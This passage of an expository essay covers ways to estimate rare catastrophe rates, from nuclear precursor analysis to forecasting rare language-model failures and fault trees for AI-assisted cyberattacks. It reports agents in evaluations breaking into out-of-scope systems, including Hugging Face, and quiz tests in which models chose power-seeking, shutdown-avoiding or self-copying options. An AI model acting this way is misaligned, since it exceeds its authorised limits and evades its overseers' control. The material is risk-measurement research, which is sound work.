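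Failures at thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage would leave plenty of people alive to report them, but a milder form of survivorship bias can still affect the data. If a researcher asks 100 companies whether an AI agent has ever put them out of business, all 100 will say no, because companies that had closed could not be surveyed.

### Adding up near misses

Nuclear engineers found more evidence in precursors, which are events that started to become accidents and then stopped. *The fair reward problem* (2019) observes that there have been few nuclear accidents but hundreds of precursors worth counting, and that an event was a nearer miss if it was more likely to have become an accident.

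The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors since 1979, after a review of the *Reactor Safety Study* recommended it. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two calculations, one for each type of event. If something went wrong that called for the safety systems, such as a power cut, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to reactor core damage. If a safety system was out of order for a while, they calculate how much that raised the chance of core damage. In both cases, they take the actual failures as given and use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that the other failures needed for an accident would also have happened.

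*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how analysts screened the 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. They dismissed 141 after a first look and studied the other 24, nine of which counted as precursors. An inspection added a tenth. In one case, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power and shut down, and its emergency generators and pumps started as they should. Analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000, which is above the usual precursor threshold of one in a million.

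To get an annual rate, an analyst adds up the probabilities and divides by the exposure:

λ = Σ pᵢ / T,

where pᵢ is the chance that near miss i would have become a catastrophe and T is the number of years.

Imagine an industry that has three near misses in one year, with probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The estimate is

(0.001 + 0.001 + 0.0001) / 1 = 0.0021 a year.

The rule of three, applied to one year without a catastrophe, would only have given an upper bound of 3 a year. The near misses make the estimate far more precise because they add knowledge of how accidents unfold. The calculation has the same form as Cornell's sum, with observed near misses in place of earthquakes.

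The estimate is still rough because two events supply 95% of it, and by chance there might have been no such events that year, or four. Even if all three probabilities are exactly right, the standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.0014, or two thirds of the estimate. Real data have the same weakness. American reactors had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and Hunter reports that two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

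### Is the sum too high or too low?

Analysts disagree about which way this method is biased, and there are good reasons to expect errors in both directions. Suppose a catastrophe requires a power cut while the backup generator is out of order. If there are 0.1 power cuts a year and the generator is out of order 1% of the time, the true rate of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

Analysts record each power cut that the generator handles as a near miss with a 0.01 probability of becoming an accident, and these near misses add 0.001 a year to the estimated rate. They also record each period when the generator was broken but no power cut came, which adds another 0.001. The total is 0.002, twice the true rate, because both sets of near misses count the risk of the same accident, a power cut while the generator is broken.

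Now suppose that severe storms cause a tenth of the power cuts and always knock out the generator as well. The chance that the generator fails in a power cut is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11, and the true rate is about 0.011 a year. An analyst who didn't know that storms cause both failures would still report 0.002.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that calculated core-damage frequencies are too low because they can't account for the dependence between the events that start accidents and the systems meant to stop them. They want regulators to stop using these frequencies. The objection also applies to precursor analysis, which uses similar plant models for its probabilities.

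The historical record gives the critics some support. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or two to five per 10,000 reactor-years. The count depends on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are treated as one event or three. The paper also claims that analysts underestimate the frequency of nuclear events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. However, the record combines different reactor designs, including the Soviet one at Chernobyl, so it isn't a direct test of the American estimates.

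In the example, double counting doubles the estimated rate, while missing the storms makes the estimate more than five times too low. Missing connections between failures looks like the bigger danger, especially for AI systems, because nobody has decades of experience with what tends to fail together in them.

### Counting AI incidents

The number of reported AI incidents is growing quickly. An IT-Online article on a study by the insurer Allianz Commercial cites MIT AI Risk Initiative figures of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The underlying reports come from the AI Incident Database, which *TIME* reporter Booth (2026) describes as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports.

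The counts can't be used directly as failure rates because they also depend on how much people use AI and what share of incidents they report. The total grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2025. If the use of AI tripled in that time, incidents per use fell by about 16%. If the share of incidents reported doubled, the true number grew by only about 27%. Nobody has measured either factor well enough to choose between these explanations.

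MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that a language model sorts the incidents into categories, so trends are only indicative. The totals are also uncertain. RockCyber, a security firm, cites the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, for counts of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, also from the AI Incident Database.

For estimating the risk of catastrophe, the mix of incidents matters more than the total. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to MIT, and the share involving fraud and manipulation has risen every year since 2021. A rise in fake videos is very weak evidence of how often an AI agent might shut down a hospital network. The seismologists could use small earthquakes to estimate the frequency of large ones because a known law connected the two, but there is no such law for AI incidents.

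Insurance claims also miss a lot. According to IT-Online, Allianz says that current claims would not put AI among the top 20 causes of commercial losses, but that confirmed claims show only part of the exposure. AI's role can be hard to identify, and insurers may file a loss under cyber or product liability. Allianz has a reason to stress hidden risks because it sells insurance, but that doesn't undermine its point about filing.

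### The agent incidents disclosed in 2026

The best candidates for AI precursors are incidents in which agents went beyond the limits their operators had set. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 such incidents from 2025 and 2026, using reports from developers, government institutes and other primary sources. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a company's production database, happened in ordinary use. In 20 of the 22, the agent caused an effect outside its permitted scope.

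In the largest case, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the intrusion. Independent investigators wrote that the agents knew the company was out of scope. A United Nations scientific panel called the case an early warning of loss of human control. In other cases, models from several developers reached real companies during tests that should have kept them away from real targets, and an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal.

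Some agents did stop, or tried to. Google's Gemini broke off all three of its intrusions once it had identified the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error kept the command from working, and it then tried to give up seven more times.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a common trigger. Six of the 22 incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permitted scope. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This ratio is per task, not per attempt, so it doesn't give the chance that an agent breaks the rules on a given attempt.

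Incidents are slow to become public. The Australian incident took place on 18 June, OpenAI detected it on 11 August and the public learned of it on 24 September. Going by the dates in Bouke's list, at least ten of the 22 incidents had happened by the end of June 2026 but became public only in July or later. An analyst who counted that spring's incidents in June would have thought the spring was quieter than it was.

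The precursor method is hard to apply to these cases because the probability that each incident would become a catastrophe is unknown. Twenty incidents in the 21 months that the search covered, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe, would give a rate of about 0.011 a year. With a chance of one in 100,000, the rate would be about 0.0001. Nuclear analysts get their probabilities from detailed models of each plant. Nobody has a comparable model of what would keep an AI agent's intrusion from becoming a disaster, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on a guessed probability. The count is also incomplete, since it includes only what Bouke's search found and what organisations chose to publish.

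### Completion, stopping and escape

Bouke proposes a model that could provide a better basis for estimating at least the earlier part of the chain, an agent going out of bounds. An agent attempts a task up to a fixed limit of K times. On each attempt, it has a chance s of completing the task as authorised, a chance g of stopping safely by giving up or asking a human, and a chance e of escaping, which means causing an effect outside its permitted scope. Otherwise it tries again. Statisticians call these competing hazards because whichever outcome comes first prevents the others.

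Let h = s + g + e, the total chance that an attempt ends the run. The agent reaches attempt t only if none of the earlier attempts ended it, which has a probability of (1 − h)^(t − 1). Multiplying by e and adding up all K attempts gives the chance of an escape:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

If a monitor can also shut the run down, its chance of doing so on each attempt goes into h as well.

The table's first two rows are Bouke's example at ten attempts. The last two use the same formula for a task the agent cannot complete.

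| Completes (s) | Stops (g) | Escapes (e) | Escape within ten attempts | Escape with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.446 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.1 |

(Bouke prints 0.092 for the first case, but the formula gives just under 0.0915, which rounds to 0.091.) In both of his cases the agent is as likely to escape as to complete the task on any attempt. Yet the chance of escape within ten attempts differs almost fivefold, because each attempt by the second agent is more likely to end the run, through either escape or completion. An escape rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the limit on attempts is reported with it. On an impossible task with no limit, an agent that never gives up will eventually escape. If it is nine times as likely to give up as to escape on each attempt, its chance of ever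 escaping is 10%.

The formula also gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of escape within a chosen limit. For the agent in the first row, a 5% limit allows at most five attempts. This assumes that the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next. They might change if the agent takes more risks after several failures or detects that it is running out of attempts.

Bouke splits e further into a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one study he cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. Counting successes alone would have made the agents look well behaved. Separating a from b matters when a developer moves an agent from a locked-down test to a customer's computer, where b may be much higher.

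Estimating the chances requires a count of attempts. When nine runs in 100 end in escape, e is about 0.01 if the runs average nine attempts and 0.045 if they average two. Readers can't work out e from an evaluation that publishes only the 9%.

Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents, published from January 2025 to September 2026, and none reported all the fields needed to estimate the full model. Eighty-seven recorded an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's rules, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a proper outcome, and 20 did both. In 79, the researchers did not separate running out of attempts from failing the task. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, so even complete results would be hard to combine.

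The audit has weaknesses. Bouke chose the questions to suit his model, and a single reader coded about half of the evaluations. When a second reader checked the 22 incident reports, the two agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task had been possible. They differed mostly because one of them thought this was unclear from the report. But even when Bouke resolved every unclear answer in the evaluations' favour, none of the evaluations with released step-by-step records met all the conditions.

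He asks developers to state in future incident reports whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, and whether it had a way to stop and used it. He also asks them to report what allowed the out-of-scope effect, how many agents took part, and when the incident happened, was discovered and became public. For evaluations, he also wants a record of the attempts that the environment blocked, near misses that incident reports usually leave out.

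## Extrapolating from tests to rarer behaviour

If a test records only passes and failures, a model that nearly failed many times gets the same score, zero failures, as one that never came close. If the test also measures how close the model came to failing, an analyst can use the closest calls to estimate how often it would fail. Hydrologists similarly use the heights of past floods to estimate the chance that a river will top a levee, even if it never has.

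AI developers need something similar because they test a model on far fewer prompts than it receives in real use. OpenAI, for example, estimates how often a model will misbehave by running it on prompts that resemble those of real users. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this simulation becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Extreme value theory

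Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. One of its standard methods, peaks over threshold, discards everything below a high threshold u and fits a curve to what is left. It works because, for most common distributions, the amount by which a value X exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

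Here y is the excess over the threshold u, σ sets its scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail in which each equal step upwards makes a value rarer by the same factor. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. When ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

Suppose one query in 100 scores above the threshold, and σ is 1. The table shows how far above the threshold the rarer queries would score.

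| Shape ξ | Excess that one query in 1,000 passes | Excess that one query in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (ceiling at 2) | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0 (exponential) | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 (heavy) | 4.3 | 61 |

In a test of 1,000 queries, about ten score above the threshold and only about one reaches the level in the middle column. Ten scores are too few to tell the shapes apart reliably, but their predictions for one query in 100,000 differ more than thirtyfold. The analyst therefore has to assume a shape or choose one using evidence beyond these scores.

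### A graded measure of failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. If one query has a p of 0.001 and another has a p of 0.000001, a test that asks each of them once will probably get no harmful answers, even though the first query is a thousand times more likely to get one.

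Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate, because a rising straight line eventually passes 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any value on a straight line converts back to a valid probability.

They then assume that the scores have an exponential tail, the case where ξ is zero. The largest value in a big sample from such a tail follows a curve called the Gumbel distribution, so they call this the Gumbel-tail method. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, an exponential tail means that

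log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The analyst plots the ten highest test scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is and fits a straight line to find a and b. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (Jones and colleagues mistakenly print a minus sign before b.) The analyst then converts that score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The line then rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

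| Number of queries | Score ψ of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.0006 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 0.011 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 | Forecast |

No query in the test had more than about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce it about one time in five. This forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the score at one in 1,000 had been −1.6, the forecast would have been 0.11, and at −1.4 it would have been 0.29.

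### Three risks from one line

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from this line. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is 0.19 for 100,000 queries. This risk matters most when an attacker can find the most effective query and repeat it.

The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level. For a level of 0.5, ψ is 0.37, and the line reaches that score at about one query in 5.4 million, so a developer could expect about that fraction of queries to produce the behaviour more than half the time.

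The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users ask each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In the example, the riskiest 1,000 of the 100,000 queries would together produce about 5.5 harmful answers on average. At least one harmful answer is therefore almost certain, even though no single query is likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

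A pass-or-fail test would have revealed much less. With one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, it would have found no harmful answer about 95% of the time. In that case, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 300 harmful answers per 100,000 queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to extract information about it. They tested models on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024.

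The Gumbel-tail forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses it to predict the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

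The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The baseline hardly improved with larger tests, because measuring ordinary queries more precisely reveals little about the worst ones.

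The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the Gumbel-tail method's error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew. A small error in the height of the tail can cause a large error in the estimate of how often queries cross a fixed level.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would write one exact sentence containing harmful information. Calculating this probability takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest later. (The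 main text gives the error in the probability itself as 0.172, but the appendix gives 0.12.) The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where no test query had reached that probability but a later one did.

### Power-seeking answers

The same method can forecast how a model will act for ordinary customers. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as to act as a medical assistant. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under them. Each question offered one acceptable action and one in which the model sought power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. Here, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the bad option under a given system prompt.

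For single questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely choice, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

Forecasting how many system prompts would make the model choose the bad option was harder. The Gumbel-tail method was off by about one order of magnitude and the baseline by about four. These experiments show that the method can work on behaviour nobody is trying to provoke. They are weaker evidence about power-seeking, because a model that picks an option in a quiz may act differently when it has real tools and a long task.

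### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found much worse results on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among another 2,050, about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

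Some error is unavoidable because the line depends on a few scores that vary by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of plotting those scores tends to make forecasts too high, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The tail may also be curved, in which case a straight line gives forecasts that are too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

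The test may also lack some kinds of prompt entirely. Suppose one prompt in 100 million contains an unusual trick that defeats the model's safeguards. A test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would include about 100. No method can predict the model's scores on these prompts from its scores on ordinary ones if the two are unrelated. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts from a few fixed instructions, so their test and deployment sets were unusually alike. Real users' prompts vary more, which may explain why the method did worse on them.

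Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a milder version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2.

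Such training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When the researchers left out the rule that prevents this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. They have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Measuring each query more cheaply

A tester needs tens of thousands of answers to a single query to measure an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of answers needed with importance sampling, a method that makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. They created an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it ran, collected harmful answers from that version, and calculated how likely the original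 model was to write each one.

If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model, the original's elicitation probability is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 answers, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling did. Their method doesn't need one exact sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. It does require access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

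Their results show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

The estimated chance of a harmful answer also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate ranged from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The smaller figure is too low to check by plain sampling, but even if it is only roughly right, a tester who tries one wording learns little about the others.

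They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was easier than forecasting real use, because the split was random, so most of the original requests had rewrites in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

These methods all need queries that produce the bad behaviour at least occasionally. But a model might fail only on inputs so unusual that no tester would find one. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out a plan for estimating the chance of such failures from the model's internal workings.

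Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action only if 20 internal features are active at the same time, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could find such an input by searching, but an analyst can calculate its probability from how often each feature is active, which is easy to observe.

To do this for a whole network, the researchers start with a description of the possible inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together. They calculate what this implies for the activity in each layer in turn, ending with a probability for the catastrophic output.

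The weakness of this estimate is that it assumes the 20 features are independent. If a single rare trigger switches on all of them and appears in one input in a million, the true chance is at least 10⁻⁶, so the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is too low by at least 34 orders of magnitude. An analyst would make the same mistake by treating a power cut and a generator failure as unrelated when storms cause both.

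The plan also needs an automatic detector for catastrophic actions, and the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet know how to build one. In 2024, it reported that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods against known probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed tiny language models, with one, two or four layers, random strings of tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write. The methods had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have found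 no examples.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Another method split the model's final internal activity into two parts and treated them as independent. It then paired every value of one part with every value of the other, turning 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by this recombination method, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

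Wu and Hilton still see a reason to look for alternatives. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a number that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit number is practically impossible, so a method that depends on finding one will fail. But treating the output as random gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ without finding such an input.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports a different ranking on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Without that adjustment, the recombination method was the strongest of the older methods.

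Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion chance can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Someone choosing an estimator therefore has to decide which error is worse. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and warn against treating them as safety guarantees.

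In 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues, including several people from the Alignment Research Center's project, reported a method that takes no samples and can outperform sampling, including on some rare events. So far it applies only to untrained networks with random weights. The language models in this benchmark are all tiny, and the event is always a single token after a string of random ones. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a large model carrying out a realistic task.

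### From harmful outputs to catastrophes

As with any failure rate per query, an analyst has to assume that real queries will resemble the test queries and that the model will behave as it did in the test. In the password game, when Schwarzer and Niekum used only the mildest prompts for the test and the rest for the simulated deployment, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

The analyst also has to assume that the test has reached the tail and that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a year of real use at a billion queries a day means extrapolating across about 8.5 orders of magnitude. On the line in the earlier example, the worst query of that year would succeed 94% of the time. The method sets no ceiling below 100% on a query's success rate, so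 any rising line eventually predicts a query that almost always works. If the model's safeguards do impose such a ceiling, the forecast will be too high.

Even with a perfect forecast of harmful answers, estimating the rate of catastrophes requires knowing what fraction of those answers lead to one. Suppose that the 100,000 queries in the example were all dangerous requests, and that a model receives 1,000 requests like them each day. At 5.5 harmful answers per 100,000 requests, it would give about 20 harmful answers a year. The annual rate of catastrophes would be 0.02 if one such answer in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, and 0.00002 if one in a million does. None of these tests measures that fraction, which depends on who receives the answer, what they could have learned elsewhere and whether they can carry out the remaining steps. The calculation also treats each answer as a separate attempt,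 which is wrong for a project that takes many queries.

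## Building the probability from a chain of events

A harmful answer or a rule-breaking agent leads to a catastrophe only if several other things also happen. Perhaps nobody has seen the whole sequence, but some of its steps happen often enough to leave records, and specialists can judge how likely others are. An analyst who lists the steps can estimate the probability of the whole sequence from the probabilities of its steps, as Cornell did with earthquakes and the shaking they cause.

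### Fault trees and event trees

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm and works backwards to whatever could have produced it. Take an invented case in which criminals use AI agents to try to black out a region by sabotaging its grid operator. They have to get into the operator's office network, cross from there to the control systems, stay undetected long enough to act, and do damage that staff can't quickly repair. All four steps are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities:

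P(all of them) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The attackers can get in by tricking an employee or by exploiting out-of-date software. Either is enough, so the analyst joins these routes with an OR gate, which multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the trick works 20% of the time and the software flaw 12.5% of the time, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.3. Adding the two would give 0.325, because it double-counts the cases where both work. Murray and colleagues also use a CHOICE gate, for attackers who can try only one route. If attackers choose the trick 60% of the time and the flaw otherwise, their chance of getting in is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.17.

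An event tree runs the other way, from a trigger to its possible outcomes. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, and the four steps succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The rate of lasting blackouts is

50 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015 a year,

or one in about 67 years. The tree also shows what happens to the other attempts.

| How the attempt ends | Attempts a year |
|---|---|
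| The attackers never get in | 35 |
| They get in but don't reach the control systems | 12 |
| They reach the control systems and staff detect them | 2.7 |
| They stay undetected but cause no lasting blackout | 0.285 |
| They cause a lasting blackout | 0.015 |

Each ending can have its own loss, so one tree can supply several points on an exceedance curve. Some of the numbers are easy to check. On these figures, staff should catch intruders in the control systems 13 or 14 times in five years. If they catch none, either the early steps are harder or the intruders are better at hiding than the analyst thought. The last probability, 0.05, is much harder to check because only three attempts a decade get that far.

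### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. An analyst can easily get this wrong by asking one specialist how often intruders go undetected and another how often damage outlasts repairs, then multiplying their answers even though both depend on whether the grid operator has enough staff.

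Suppose the operator is short-staffed during half of the attempts. In that half, the last two steps succeed with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.09, and in the other half with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.05, so both specialists would give the same answers as before. But the chance that both steps succeed is

½ × (0.18 × 0.09) + ½ × (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0082,

where simple multiplication gave 0.005. The annual rate rises from 0.015 to 0.025.

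The error can be far larger. If every attempt that passed the hardest step also passed the other three, 5% of attempts would succeed and there would be 2.5 blackouts a year. The four averages are therefore compatible with any rate from zero to 2.5 a year. To narrow that range, the analyst needs to know how the steps are related.

A Bayesian network records those relationships in a diagram, with a node for each event and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Here, staffing would be a node with arrows to the last two steps. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities when something happens. If intruders have gone undetected, the chance that the operator is short-staffed rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.18 / 0.1 = 90%. The chance of lasting damage then rises from 5% to 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 8.2%. Replacing 0.05 with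 0.082 in the original multiplication gives the correct rate, 0.025 a year.

When alternative routes share a step, treating the routes as independent overstates the probability that at least one succeeds. Suppose two routes each have an independent 50% chance of reaching the same locked door, which opens 10% of the time. An analyst who treats the complete routes as independent gets 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. But the door's outcome is the same for both routes, so the correct probability is the 75% chance that at least one route reaches the door multiplied by the 10% chance that it opens, or 7.5%. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate a shared step once rather than separately for each route.

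### From benchmark scores to annual losses

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for building such models of AI risk, along with a report that applied it to cyberattacks. The method, which Murray and colleagues set out, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is realistic and representative.
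2. Split each scenario into the four factors described earlier: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage.
3. Estimate these four factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. Choose tests of AI systems whose scores should indicate how much help a system would give.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change with the score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

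The expected annual loss is the product of the four factors, so small increases in each one compound. An AI system that raised each factor by 30% would almost triple the loss.

In the third step, specialists review the estimates. To test whether one reviewer was checking them, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of his twelve probabilities, and he objected to all three. This is a good sign, but the test covered only one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to catch than an honest estimate that is somewhat wrong.

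Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, linking their risk models to two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges of the kind used in competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. They rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select five. For each selected task, the experts imagine an AI system that reliably solves it and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this system could break into a company's network.

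An expert might answer 30% for no AI, 35% for a system that can solve the middle task and 50% for one that can solve the hardest. Anyone can then use a new system's benchmark score to find its estimated effect. The link between benchmark scores and an attack's steps is weaker for some steps than for others. For example, many attacks begin with a deceptive email, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

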